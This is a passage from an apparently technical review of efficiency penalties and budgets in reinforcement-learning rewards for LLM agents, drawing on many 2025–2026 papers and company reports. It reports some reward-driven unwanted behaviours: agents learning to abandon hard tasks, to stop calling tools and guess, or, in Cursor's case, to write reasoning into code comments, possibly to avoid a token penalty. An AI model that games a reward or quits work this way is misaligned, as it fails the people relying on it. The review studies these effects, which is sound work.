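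Another of their runs applied an ordinary additive penalty of 0.3 × length ÷ limit to every answer and ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. Training can therefore collapse with an additive penalty. But it can also collapse with a bonus given only to correct answers, so this run doesn't show that penalizing failed answers caused the collapse.

Even the run that did not collapse lost accuracy. It used 59% fewer tokens than the original model and scored only 4.4 points lower on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. A model trained for accuracy alone used 26% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy there, and scored 56.2% on OlympiadBench.

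Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives the bonus only to correct answers. The bonus starts small, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy drops. The model reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens and kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench. However, the size of the bonus cancels out when all answers in a group are correct, so shrinking it weakens its effect mainly in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Training with the fixed bonus also avoided collapse in one of two runs, so establishing that the adjustments prevent collapse would take several runs.

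### An agent that stopped calling tools

Penalizing tool calls only in successful rollouts doesn't prevent collapse either. Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO, which gives a successful rollout less reward the more calls it makes relative to the shortest successful one, and used it to train 4B, 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models. After update 300, the 27B model's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout. In a longer run of 1,000 updates, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4B and 9B models kept calling tools. The 27B model's GAIA score with OTC-PO comes from a copy saved before the collapse.

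The paper reporting this collapse proposes a rival to OTC-PO, so an independent replication would be useful. But the collapse is easy to explain, because a large model already knows many answers. Once it answers a question correctly without searching, every later attempt that uses search earns less reward than a lucky guess. When all eight rollouts in a group skip the tools, there is no tool-using rollout to compare them with, so training doesn't push the model back toward searching even if its guesses are repeatedly wrong.

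The researchers' own method, CARE-PO, didn't collapse when trained at 27B with the same learning rate. In the 1,000-update run, it settled at about three calls per rollout. One difference is its fixed call budget, which doesn't tighten as the agent's rollouts get shorter. But in a group where every rollout succeeds with all the evidence, the one with the fewest calls still scores highest, and the division magnifies its lead. A fixed budget alone may therefore not prevent collapse.

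The penalty for missing evidence probably matters more. With it, skipping a necessary search never raises the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can't change the order of the rewards.

The stored successful run that CARE-PO adds to each group can also help prevent collapse. If all eight rollouts make no tool calls and answer wrongly, each failure has an advantage of −0.35 and the stored run has an advantage of +2.83, regardless of how large its positive reward is. Training then moves the model back towards using tools.

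The stored run is less helpful if all eight rollouts guess correctly without calls. Each guess earns 1.00, while the longer stored run usually earns less. CARE-PO sets the stored run's negative advantage to zero, but each guess still has an advantage of +0.35, so training encourages guessing. Ye and colleagues didn't test the fixed budget or the stored run separately, so it's unclear which part of the method prevented the collapse.

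### Normalising success and cost separately

The most direct remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that a cost term's effect is again proportional to its size. But a small reward can then be too weak to learn from. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a project at NVIDIA, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division and 0% without it. The division probably helped by magnifying format differences among rollouts with similar correctness scores, much as it magnifies a tiny cost term.

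GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. It then divides the sum by the standard deviation across the whole batch of tasks. With a weight of 0.1 on calls, the success part is zero for every rollout in the group of four successes, and the call part runs from +0.13 to −0.13 before the batch step. In a group where half the rollouts fail, the success part is +1 or −1 and the call part is still around a tenth as large. The weight therefore keeps the call part small in both groups.

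Separate normalisation doesn't remove the push towards short failures, though. If all four rollouts fail, the call part still favours the shortest, so the designer needs a gate as well. Liu and colleagues tested both changes on the mathematics model DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers over the limit:

| Length reward for | GRPO | GDPO |
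|---|---|---|
| Any answer within the limit | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Correct answers only | 53.3%, 29.2% over | 57.7%, 12.3% over |

The untrained model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit. Only both changes together improved on that accuracy. Some of the gain from rewarding only correct answers may come from allowing more long answers. The smaller 1.5B model also got worse after about 400 updates under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO.

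Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Only 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to short answers being easier to learn than correct ones. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group may also contribute. If only one of 16 answers is over the limit, its length advantage is −3.87. If half of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has a success advantage of +1. A correct but overlong answer then has a total advantage of −0.94 at a weight of 0.5 and +0.03 at 0.25, so training discourages it at every weight they tried except the lowest.

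### Protecting long successes

A cost term can also give a success a negative advantage in a group that mixes successes and failures, as with the 40-call fix in the earlier examples. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that if 15 of 16 answers are correct, some of the longer correct ones will inevitably have negative advantages. It sets the penalty's strength so that a correct answer of average length usually doesn't have a negative advantage.

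*DRPO* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) avoids the problem by comparing correct answers only with each other. It gives each correct answer a positive weight that falls with length, and training makes all of them more likely, especially the short ones. For successes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 calls, one setting would give weights of 1.82, 1.10, 0.67 and 0.41. The designer controls how fast the weights fall, and no later division cancels that choice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO shortened answers to simple arithmetic problems by 77% and lost 1.1% of accuracy, while a rival method shortened them by 68% and lost 4.3%.

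*QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and changes which rollouts the model learns from. From each group of 16 answers, it keeps eight with about the same ratio of correct to wrong, preferring short correct answers and long wrong ones. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on AIME 2024 from 12,237 to 9,223 tokens, with accuracy at 57.9% instead of 57.1%. Training still discourages long failures more often than short ones, but only in groups that also contain a success. Half the generated answers go unused, which would waste a lot of compute for agents whose rollouts take hours.

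Another option is to multiply the penalty by the standard deviation of the success rewards, as *REI* (2026) does for a penalty based on the category of an output. If every rollout in a group succeeds, that standard deviation is zero and so is the penalty. This prevents a tiny penalty from dominating the training signal, but it also removes any incentive to make fewer calls on tasks the agent always solves, where reducing them is probably safest. QLPO has the same limitation.

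### Is the penalty to blame?

Liu and colleagues argue in *DLER* that training for efficiency lowers accuracy because of poor optimisation, and that the design of the penalty matters much less. They used one of the simplest penalties, in which an answer earned 1 if it was correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its answers got shorter. When they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 updates and ended roughly 3% above the GRPO run at a similar length.

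They also raised the upper limit that GRPO places on how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit had often affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models use to start a new line of reasoning, and raising it let the model keep exploring. They discarded groups in which every answer earned 0 or every answer earned 1 as well. With all these changes, the model recovered its original accuracy with answers over 70% shorter.

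This is good evidence that the same penalty can succeed or fail depending on the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the penalty's design doesn't matter, because a strict cutoff avoids two of the problems above. It doesn't reward wrong answers for being short, and it rewards correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens equally, so the division has no small differences to magnify. The later GDPO experiments also used the higher limit and discarded uniform groups, but accuracy still fell under GRPO, and rewarding brevity only in correct answers still helped.

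A developer who combines DLER's filter with a penalty for each call has to filter on success alone. If all four rollouts in a group succeed but make different numbers of calls, their total rewards differ, so a filter on total reward would keep the group that causes the problem.

### When to introduce the cost

A model that has just started using a tool often uses it badly, so its early calls may add cost without adding successes. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that a strong penalty at this stage can teach the model to avoid tools altogether. They don't switch the penalty on at a set time. Instead, its strength depends on how often the group succeeds:

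> reward = original reward × (failure rate + success rate × e^(−extra calls))

A rollout's extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout in its group. In a group of 16, a correct rollout with two extra calls keeps 89% of its reward if two rollouts are correct, but only 24% if 14 are. In the paper's tests, changing the strength of the penalty made little difference to performance during roughly the first 25 updates, when the model still failed often.

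Chen and colleagues also taught the models to use tools through ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Skipping that stage lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA from 54.1 to 32.7, while its calls stayed at about two per question. Removing the penalty instead raised the calls to 3.5 and lowered the score to 51.2. These results support teaching tool use first, but they don't show how much delaying the penalty helps, because the study didn't compare introducing the same penalty early and late.

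Dividing by each group's standard deviation also undermines the strategy of starting with a tiny efficiency penalty and raising it slowly. When every attempt in a group succeeds, even a tiny penalty affects training at nearly full strength from the first update. A developer who wants to delay the effect should keep the penalty at exactly zero until the agent uses its tools well, or avoid this division.

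Even when the cost term is introduced late, training can still collapse if it continues too long. In Lee and colleagues' second run without a penalty on wrong answers, the model scored 87.8% with half its original tokens at update 400, but it had collapsed by update 800. A developer who regularly saved copies of the model and tested them on both easy and hard tasks could have kept the one from update 400.

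## Budgets: cost as a limit instead of a price

To set a penalty, a developer has to decide how many calls a fix is worth. Many developers can't say, but they often know what they can afford, because a customer's plan covers a certain number of tokens or a user will wait only two minutes. With a budget, they can use that number directly. The agent should succeed as often as possible without exceeding it:

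> maximise the success rate, subject to cost ≤ B

B is the limit. On the invented bug, a limit of 15 calls rules out exhaustive search, which takes 40, so patch-and-test is best with a success rate of 90%. A limit of 8 calls leaves only the quick patch, at 70%. As with a gated reward, the best strategies are the same for the hard variant, and quitting is never best as long as some strategy fits within the limit and occasionally works.

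A limit can also select a strategy that no constant price would, such as the earlier eight-call strategy under a limit of ten.

The drawback, as with a step cap, is that calls below the limit carry no penalty. Success can also jump at a particular limit. Raising the limit from 11 calls to 12 adds 20 points of success, while raising it from 12 to 39 adds nothing. A developer who picks a round number without knowing where the jump is may lose many fixes to save one call.

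### An average limit or a limit on every attempt

Researchers usually state such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, for which Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The constrained version also attaches a cost to each action, and the agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold.

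"Expected" here means on average, which is a much looser requirement than a limit on every attempt. Suppose an agent faces 100 ordinary bugs and 100 hard ones. If no attempt may exceed eight calls, it uses the quick patch on all of them, which takes 1,000 calls and fixes 77 bugs. If only the average has to stay within eight, it can use 1,600 calls in total. Its best strategy is then to patch and test all the ordinary bugs, which takes 1,200 calls and fixes 90, and use the remaining 400 calls for quick patches on 80 of the hard ones, which fixes 5.6 more.

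The average limit gets more bugs fixed because the agent can move calls to the bugs where they help most. But the agent also abandons 20 hard bugs without trying, just as it might under an additive penalty. At the best allocation, it behaves as if each call had a price of 0.014, which makes a quick patch on a hard bug worth the same as quitting.

### Letting training find the price

The Lagrangian method uses this connection between limits and prices. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, as before, but adjusts the price during training:

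> reward = s − λ × (c ÷ B − 1)
>
> new λ = λ + η × (average cost ÷ B − 1), but never below 0

The symbols s and c mean the same as before, and η (eta) controls how fast the price moves. The price rises when the agent exceeds the limit on average and falls when it stays under the limit.

Suppose the average limit for the ordinary bug is eight calls, η is 0.01, and the agent switches at once to whichever strategy scores best. The price starts at zero, so the agent searches exhaustively. It makes 40 calls, five times the limit, and the price rises to 0.04. Patch-and-test now scores best, but its 12 calls are still 50% over the limit, so the price keeps rising by 0.005 per update. After 38 more updates it passes 0.229, and the quick patch scores best. The quick patch's five calls are under the limit, so the price falls until patch-and-test scores best again, and the agent alternates between the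 two.

Over many updates it uses patch-and-test three times out of seven and averages eight calls. A real agent changes more gradually, but the example shows a weakness of the method. The average over training meets the limit, while a copy of the model saved at any one point may make 12 calls or five.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied the method to the length of a reasoning model's answers. The plain version failed. Early in training, answers became extremely short and the reward dropped sharply. Whenever the price is above zero, a shorter answer earns more than a longer one with the same result, even if both are far below the limit. They therefore changed the penalty so that it starts only at the limit:

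> penalty = λ × (length ÷ B − 1) above the limit, and 0 below it

The length penalty still depends on the average length, so it returns to zero when answers are short enough. Training then continues with the success reward alone.

Liu and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which probably worsened the collapse by magnifying small differences in length between correct answers. With the changed penalty, correct answers below the limit all get the same reward, so the division has no difference to magnify. But the penalty's weight still cancels out when every answer in a group is correct and some exceed the limit. Raising the weight increases the pressure to shorten answers only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, so the method controls length less smoothly than its formula suggests.

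They also cap the penalty rate so that a correct answer of any length scores higher than a wrong one within the limit. As with other additive penalties, the model still has an incentive to give up. In tests with a limit of 1,500 tokens, they capped the rate at 0.3. At that rate, a 4,000-token answer loses half a point, so a short wrong answer scores higher on average unless attempts of that length succeed more than half the time.

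The table gives average results over four mathematics benchmarks for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model without tools:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Success only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Limit of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Limit of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| Limit of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With the 2,000-token limit, the model used 52% fewer tokens than before training and lost less than a point of accuracy. Some of that reduction would have happened without the limit, because training on success alone cut token use by a third. That cut probably came from stopping every answer at about 4,000 tokens during training. The model trained with the limit used 29% fewer tokens than the one trained on success alone, and its accuracy was nearly two points higher.

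All three trained models exceeded their limits in testing. The model trained with a 2,000-token limit averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on the much harder AIME. An average limit applies to the mix of tasks in training, so a customer with harder tasks will get longer answers.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the changed penalty can lower the success rate in an idealised version of training. The bound is the limit divided by the maximum length. For a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, it is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much more informative than the bound.

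### One agent for many budgets

A limit on average cost suits a company that pays one monthly bill, but it's of little use to someone who needs an answer in the next ten steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained agents to stay within a limit that applies to each attempt and that the user can change from one task to the next (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026).

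The prompt states the total budget at the start so that the agent can plan from the first turn. After every turn, the agent also sees how much is left, because the best next action depends on it. An agent with 20 steps left can check an app's documentation before using it, but with only two left it had better act.

They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out a person's requests by writing Python that operates simulated apps, and on BabyAI, the grid of rooms. On AppWorld they limited the tokens the agent generates, its calls to the apps' programming interfaces, or its steps, each of which is one turn with one block of code. On BabyAI they limited turns. They trained separate agents for each of the eight combinations of model and limit, so no agent had to manage tokens and steps together.

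For AppWorld, the six training budgets in each setting were based on how much an agent trained on success alone used per run. They ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of that agent's runs, which was 10 to 29 steps for the 9B model. During training, each group of eight rollouts shared one task and one budget.

The comparison covers eleven reward functions, including success alone, in the same training pipeline. The pipeline doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty keeps its meaning. Here u is the cost divided by the budget, so an attempt is over budget when u is above 1:

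- **Trunc** stops the rollout before it exceeds the budget and pays 1 for a success by then. DLER's length limit works the same way.
- **Gate** lets the rollout continue, but pays 1 only for a success within budget and 0 for everything else.
- **Gate-Neg** does the same, except that every rollout over budget earns −1, whether it succeeded or not.
- **Linear-Cost** pays s − u ÷ 2, subtracting at most 1. The charge begins with the first step.
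- **Sigmoid-Gate** pays s within budget. Beyond it, an S-shaped penalty grows with the overrun, from 0 towards 1.
- **Dual** pays s within budget and makes two deductions beyond it. One is half the relative overrun, up to 0.5. The other is a fixed charge, also up to 0.5, which training adjusts separately for each budget. The charge rises when more than 5% of rollouts at that budget overspend and falls otherwise.

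On the ordinary bug with a budget of ten calls, they give these average rewards:

| Reward function | Quick patch (5 calls) | Patch and test (12 calls) | Exhaustive search (40 calls) | Best strategy, hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Exhaustive search |
| Trunc, Gate | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | Quick patch |
| Gate-Neg | 0.70 | −1 | −1 | Quick patch |
| Linear-Cost | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.08 | Quit |
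| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.08 | Quick patch |
| Dual, charge of 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 | Quick patch |
| Dual, charge of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.08 | Quick patch |

Sigmoid-Gate scores a quick patch within budget almost the same as patch-and-test that runs two calls over, so an agent that often succeeds loses little by going slightly over budget. Linear-Cost is in effect an additive penalty, and on the hard variant it again favours quitting.

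Dual starts with a charge of zero, which makes patch-and-test the best strategy. Every patch-and-test rollout is over budget, so the charge rises. Once it exceeds 0.1, which takes two updates with the 9B settings, the quick patch becomes the best strategy. The charge then falls by only 0.003 per update while the agent stays within budget. Using one charge for all budgets would be worse, because an agent could exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying well under the generous ones.

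### What the comparison found

Lamb and colleagues score an agent by the share of tasks it solves within budget. At each budget they take the best of the ten budget-dependent rewards and measure how far the others fall short. Mean regret is the average shortfall over all eight settings, in percentage points:

| Reward function | Mean regret | Budgets where it came within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
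| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |

Of the other four, two had a regret of about 4.3. *Rate*, which uses Dual's adjustable charge without the deduction for the size of the overrun, had 7.46. *Linear-Mag*, which uses only the deduction, had 14.01. Dual's two parts did much better together than either did alone, probably because each helps in different groups of rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group exceed the budget, the charge is the same for all of them and cancels out of the comparison, but the deduction is still smallest for those that exceeded it least. If only some stay within budget, the charge clearly separates them from the rest, even those only slightly over.

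The differences at the top of the table are too small to rank the reward functions reliably. Each function had one training run per setting. When Lamb and colleagues ran two of them twice more in one setting, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by about ten points at medium budgets and the three Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few. Averaging over eight settings removes some of this noise, but the 0.41-point gap between Dual and Gate could easily reverse if the runs were repeated. Gate's good result is more interesting than Dual's narrow lead because Gate has no penalty to set or adjust. It rewards only success and counts finishing on time as part of the task.

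Gate and Trunc reward the same attempts, but Trunc's regret is more than twice Gate's. Under Trunc, training excludes whatever the agent does after the limit. Under Gate, a rollout that passes the limit continues but gets no reward, and its advantage is negative if another rollout in its group succeeded within the limit. The update then discourages everything the agent did in that rollout, including the steps after the limit.

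Lamb and colleagues explain the difference this way, and the explanation makes sense for compliance. It's less obvious why discouraging late steps should raise a score that ignores everything after the limit. Perhaps it also discourages the slow behavior that led to those steps, but they didn't test this separately. Trunc does have the practical advantage of generating less text per rollout, so a developer with fixed computing power could train on more rollouts.

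Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks in time, probably because of how the reward works. Suppose an agent is close to its limit and will overspend if its next step doesn't finish the task. Under Gate-Neg, stopping earns 0, while continuing earns 1 if the step finishes the task and −1 if it doesn't, so the agent should stop unless its chance of finishing is better than even. Under Gate, continuing can't lower its reward. Gate-Neg therefore suits cases where an overrun does real damage, and Gate suits those where the agent is simply cut off.

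### The baseline that read the budget and ignored it

The agent trained on success alone received the same budget in its prompt, the same running count and the same advice. It improved on the untrained model, but its compliance with the budget remained weak, and it solved fewer tasks in time than the agents trained with the better budget rewards. It used more resources on harder tasks, but roughly the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated.

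The prompt for step budgets advises the agent to put several calls into one block of code, since a block counts as one step however many calls it contains. In runs that stayed within a budget of 15 steps, the untrained 9B model made 1.45 calls per step, and the one trained on success alone made 1.03. So success-only training removed a habit that saves steps. The prompt also says to write small chunks of code and check that everything works, which is sensible advice when steps aren't penalized. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step at a budget of 10 and 1.5 to 1.6 at a budget of 32, so they combined more calls when they had fewer steps.

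This is good evidence that stating a budget isn't enough if ignoring it has no consequences in training. It doesn't show that budget rewards make better agents in general, because the score counts only success within budget, which is what Gate rewards and what the success-only agent was never trained to achieve. Some of the budget rewards also failed to beat the success-only agent in some settings.

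When Lamb and colleagues counted every success, including late ones, the success rate on AppWorld generally rose with resource use, for both model sizes and all three resources. Tighter budgets reduced both resource use and the number of tasks solved. A developer who wants the most tasks solved, even if some are solved late, would choose a generous budget or none.

The trained agents also responded sensibly to budgets they hadn't seen in training. Without further training, the agents with step budgets kept much of their advantage on a harder set of AppWorld tasks and on ASTRA, a benchmark of tasks with email, calendars and contacts. But ASTRA used the same Python interface, so this is weak evidence about agents that work in a different way. No reward produced perfect compliance, so if exceeding the budget is unacceptable, the developer still has to cut the agent off.

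### Controlling costs without changing the reward

Since a developer may need a cut-off anyway, they could train the agent on success alone and leave all cost control to the software around it. Developers can change that software when prices change, without retraining the agent. This approach also works for the many developers who use a model through a provider and can't train it. And because the software doesn't affect training, it can't teach the agent to quit hard tasks.

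The simplest such control is a running count in the prompt. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one to search agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. After every tool result, they showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many remained. The prompt also began with advice on how to act when much or little of the budget was left.

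On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take persistent web research, accuracy rose by one to two points for all three models with a budget of 100 calls per tool. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also compared different budgets:

| Version | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No count | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
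| Running count | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues stress that the agent with the count matches the accuracy of the larger budget at 31.3% lower cost. At the same budget of ten, however, it makes more calls and costs more than the agent without the count. The count raised accuracy by 2.5 points by getting the agent to use more of its budget. Agents without it tended to stop too soon. Given 100 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 14, either because it had settled on an answer or because it was stuck.

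Early stopping deals with the opposite problem, where an agent continues with a task it won't solve. A gated reward does nothing to prevent this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested early stopping on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and simulated warehouse management.

They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and asked the same model at every turn how much more of its budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

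Losing a few successes to early stopping can be a good trade. Suppose an agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 and every run uses the same number of tokens. Halving the tokens in the 40 failures saves enough tokens for 20 full runs. If early stopping also loses three successes, the agent can use the saved tokens on 20 new tasks of the same kind and solve about 12. The trade is worse for someone who needs one of those three tasks done.

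The savings would be larger if the models detected failure sooner. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. All five underestimated how much they would still need more often than they overestimated it. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it also wrongly gave up most often, at 6.6% of the points it was asked about in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at 2.2% and saved the least. The figures come from replayed runs and exclude the tokens the questions would use, so a live system would save less.

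Lin and colleagues trained some of this judgement separately from the agent's main task. Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting success on the puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%. When the model went through reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, it either declared every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Trained estimators retained only 17% to 36% of their reward on a different kind of task, so a developer would probably need to train one for each kind of work.

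Software can also block single tool calls instead of ending the whole run. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolGate* for agents that answer questions about images with six tools, such as text recognition, object detection and cropping. To measure the effect of the calls, they asked a Qwen3-VL-30B agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Only 11.8% of the calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9.9% did the reverse. The other 78.3% left the answer unchanged, though some of these may have helped later.

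Their filter is a small statistical classifier. It reads a text summary of the run and the agent's proposed call, then either lets the call through or returns a message that the call was skipped. They trained it to allow calls like those that had corrected an answer in a successful run. A version trained on image datasets other than the test benchmarks cut the agent's calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question and its token use by 36%, while accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. With training data from the test benchmarks, accuracy reached 72.5%.

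With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the filter left only 0.20 calls per question. Average accuracy didn't change, but accuracy fell by more than a point on both benchmarks of high-resolution images, where cropping and enlarging should matter most. Much of the waste came from particular tools. A filter given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1% accuracy and cut cost by 25%, so a developer might get much of the benefit by removing a tool or two.

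Such a filter can also block calls that change nothing, which a success-only reward does not discourage. However, the filter does not train the agent to stop proposing blocked calls, so the agent still uses tokens on them.

With any of these controls, the developer still has to decide what success is worth, but does so later and in a place where the decision is much easier to change. A filter needs a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more useful calls along with the useless ones. Early stopping saves tokens but loses a few successes.

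### Why prompts help some agents and not others

The running count helped all three models that Liu and colleagues tested. But when Ye and colleagues stated a budget to their 9B model on GAIA, its success fell and it made no fewer calls. The untrained models in the Apple and Oxford comparison also did badly, with a count much like the one given to the search agents. Given 36 steps, more than any budget used in training, the comparison's untrained 9B model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget, and its untrained 4B model solved 19%.

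Model size is the obvious explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are far more capable than a model with 9 billion parameters. A small model may read a number correctly but still fail to plan around it. But the prompts also had to correct different problems. The search agents stopped too early, and a reminder that they had 90 searches left is enough reason to continue. An agent that wastes calls has to work out which ones to drop, and the number of calls remaining doesn't help with that.

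Liu and colleagues also compared their filter with prompts, and the results support this second explanation. When told to use tools sparingly, the 30B agent made 2.40 calls instead of 2.73, but its token use hardly fell and its accuracy dropped by a percentage point. When asked to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. The agent apparently judged its own calls poorly, while a much simpler classifier with examples of useful and useless calls judged them fairly well.

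Large models have some of the same trouble. The models that Lin and colleagues tested recognised failure late and underestimated what they would need, even though they were at least as strong as the models given the running count. An agent that expects to finish in three steps but needs ten won't plan its last ten steps well, even if the count in its prompt is accurate.

Training on budgets seems to help small models in ways that prompting alone doesn't, since the trained and untrained agents in the Apple and Oxford comparison received the same text. The evidence is less clear for larger models, because Lamb and colleagues trained none above 9 billion parameters and the running count was tested mostly on agents that used too little of their budget. A more useful test would give a tight limit to a strong model that wastes calls, with a prompt but no budget training.

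## What developers of large models report doing

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Companies that sell agents train far larger models, and several describe the efficiency terms in their rewards. Their reports help show which terms work well enough to use in a product. They give weaker evidence of how much each term contributes, because companies usually change the data, tasks and reward together from one model to the next.

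### Penalties on long answers in 2025

Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, with a score that compares each answer's length with the other answers to the same question:

> length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Moonshot added a weighted length score to the reward. Correct answers of 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens get scores of +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50. A wrong answer gets its score only if the score is negative, so long wrong answers lose reward but short ones gain nothing. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this formula magnifies small differences. If three answers have 4,000 tokens and one has 4,100, the longest still gets −0.50. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it trained without the penalty first and then switched it on.

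DAPO, from the same year, penalizes only answers close to the length limit, using the formula that Yu and colleagues later adopted for agents. Both methods were designed for models that produce one long answer. An agent also makes tool calls, reads their output and spends time waiting, and by 2026 some developers were penalizing those as well.

### A price that falls as the work gets longer

Cursor, the company behind a code editor of the same name, built its coding agent on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. As it explains in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it first trained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate its customers' sessions. To make the agent quick on easy requests without rushing hard ones, it added a length penalty:

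> penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool output, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The settings k and q determine how the penalty curves. At q = 0, each unit of x adds the same penalty. At k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1), which is 2 for 3 units, 4 for 8 units and 6 for 15 units, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Cursor reasons that people notice an extra step more when a job takes a few calls than when it takes hundreds.

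The curve can change what the agent does on hard tasks. Suppose every call on the invented bug counts as one unit, and the designer multiplies this last penalty by 0.02. Patch-and-test is then the best strategy on the ordinary variant, scoring 0.80. On the hard variant, the quick patch scores 0.012, slightly more than quitting, which was best under a constant penalty of 0.02 per call. If the designer multiplies by 0.025 instead, quitting is again best on the hard variant.

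A penalty per call that falls as calls accumulate also gives an agent less reason to abandon an attempt that is going badly. After 12 calls, another 28 would reduce the reward by 0.11 under the curved penalty, compared with 0.56 under the constant penalty per call.

Cursor says that such penalties led the model to learn efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This makes sense, because the penalty depends on turns as well as calls, so three calls in one turn are penalized less than three calls in three turns. But Cursor doesn't support the claim by comparing the model with one trained without the penalty.

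Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because this division magnifies small differences between equally correct rollouts. It drops the division by length too. It tried DAPO's practice of ignoring rollouts that exceed the maximum length, saw no benefit at small scale, and kept those rollouts in training.

Several other rewards and penalties directly target coding style, communication and poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. Cursor also watches for new unwanted behaviours during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct one. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

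The comments could be a side effect of the length penalty. If the penalty is higher for thinking tokens than for tokens in tool calls, an agent can reduce it by moving its thoughts into the code it writes. Cursor doesn't say that this was the cause, but a designer who penalizes some kinds of token more than others should expect some of this behavior.

### Charging for time

MiniMax prices the user's waiting time, which an agent can cut by running calls in parallel. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it gives this reward for its agents:

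> speed reward = h(completion time ÷ baseline time)
>
> total reward = α × process reward + β × speed reward + task reward

The function h falls as completion time rises, and α and β are weights. The process reward covers the agent's conduct during the task and includes penalties for mixing languages and for badly formatted tool calls. MiniMax says it wants to make the agent look for work it can do in parallel.

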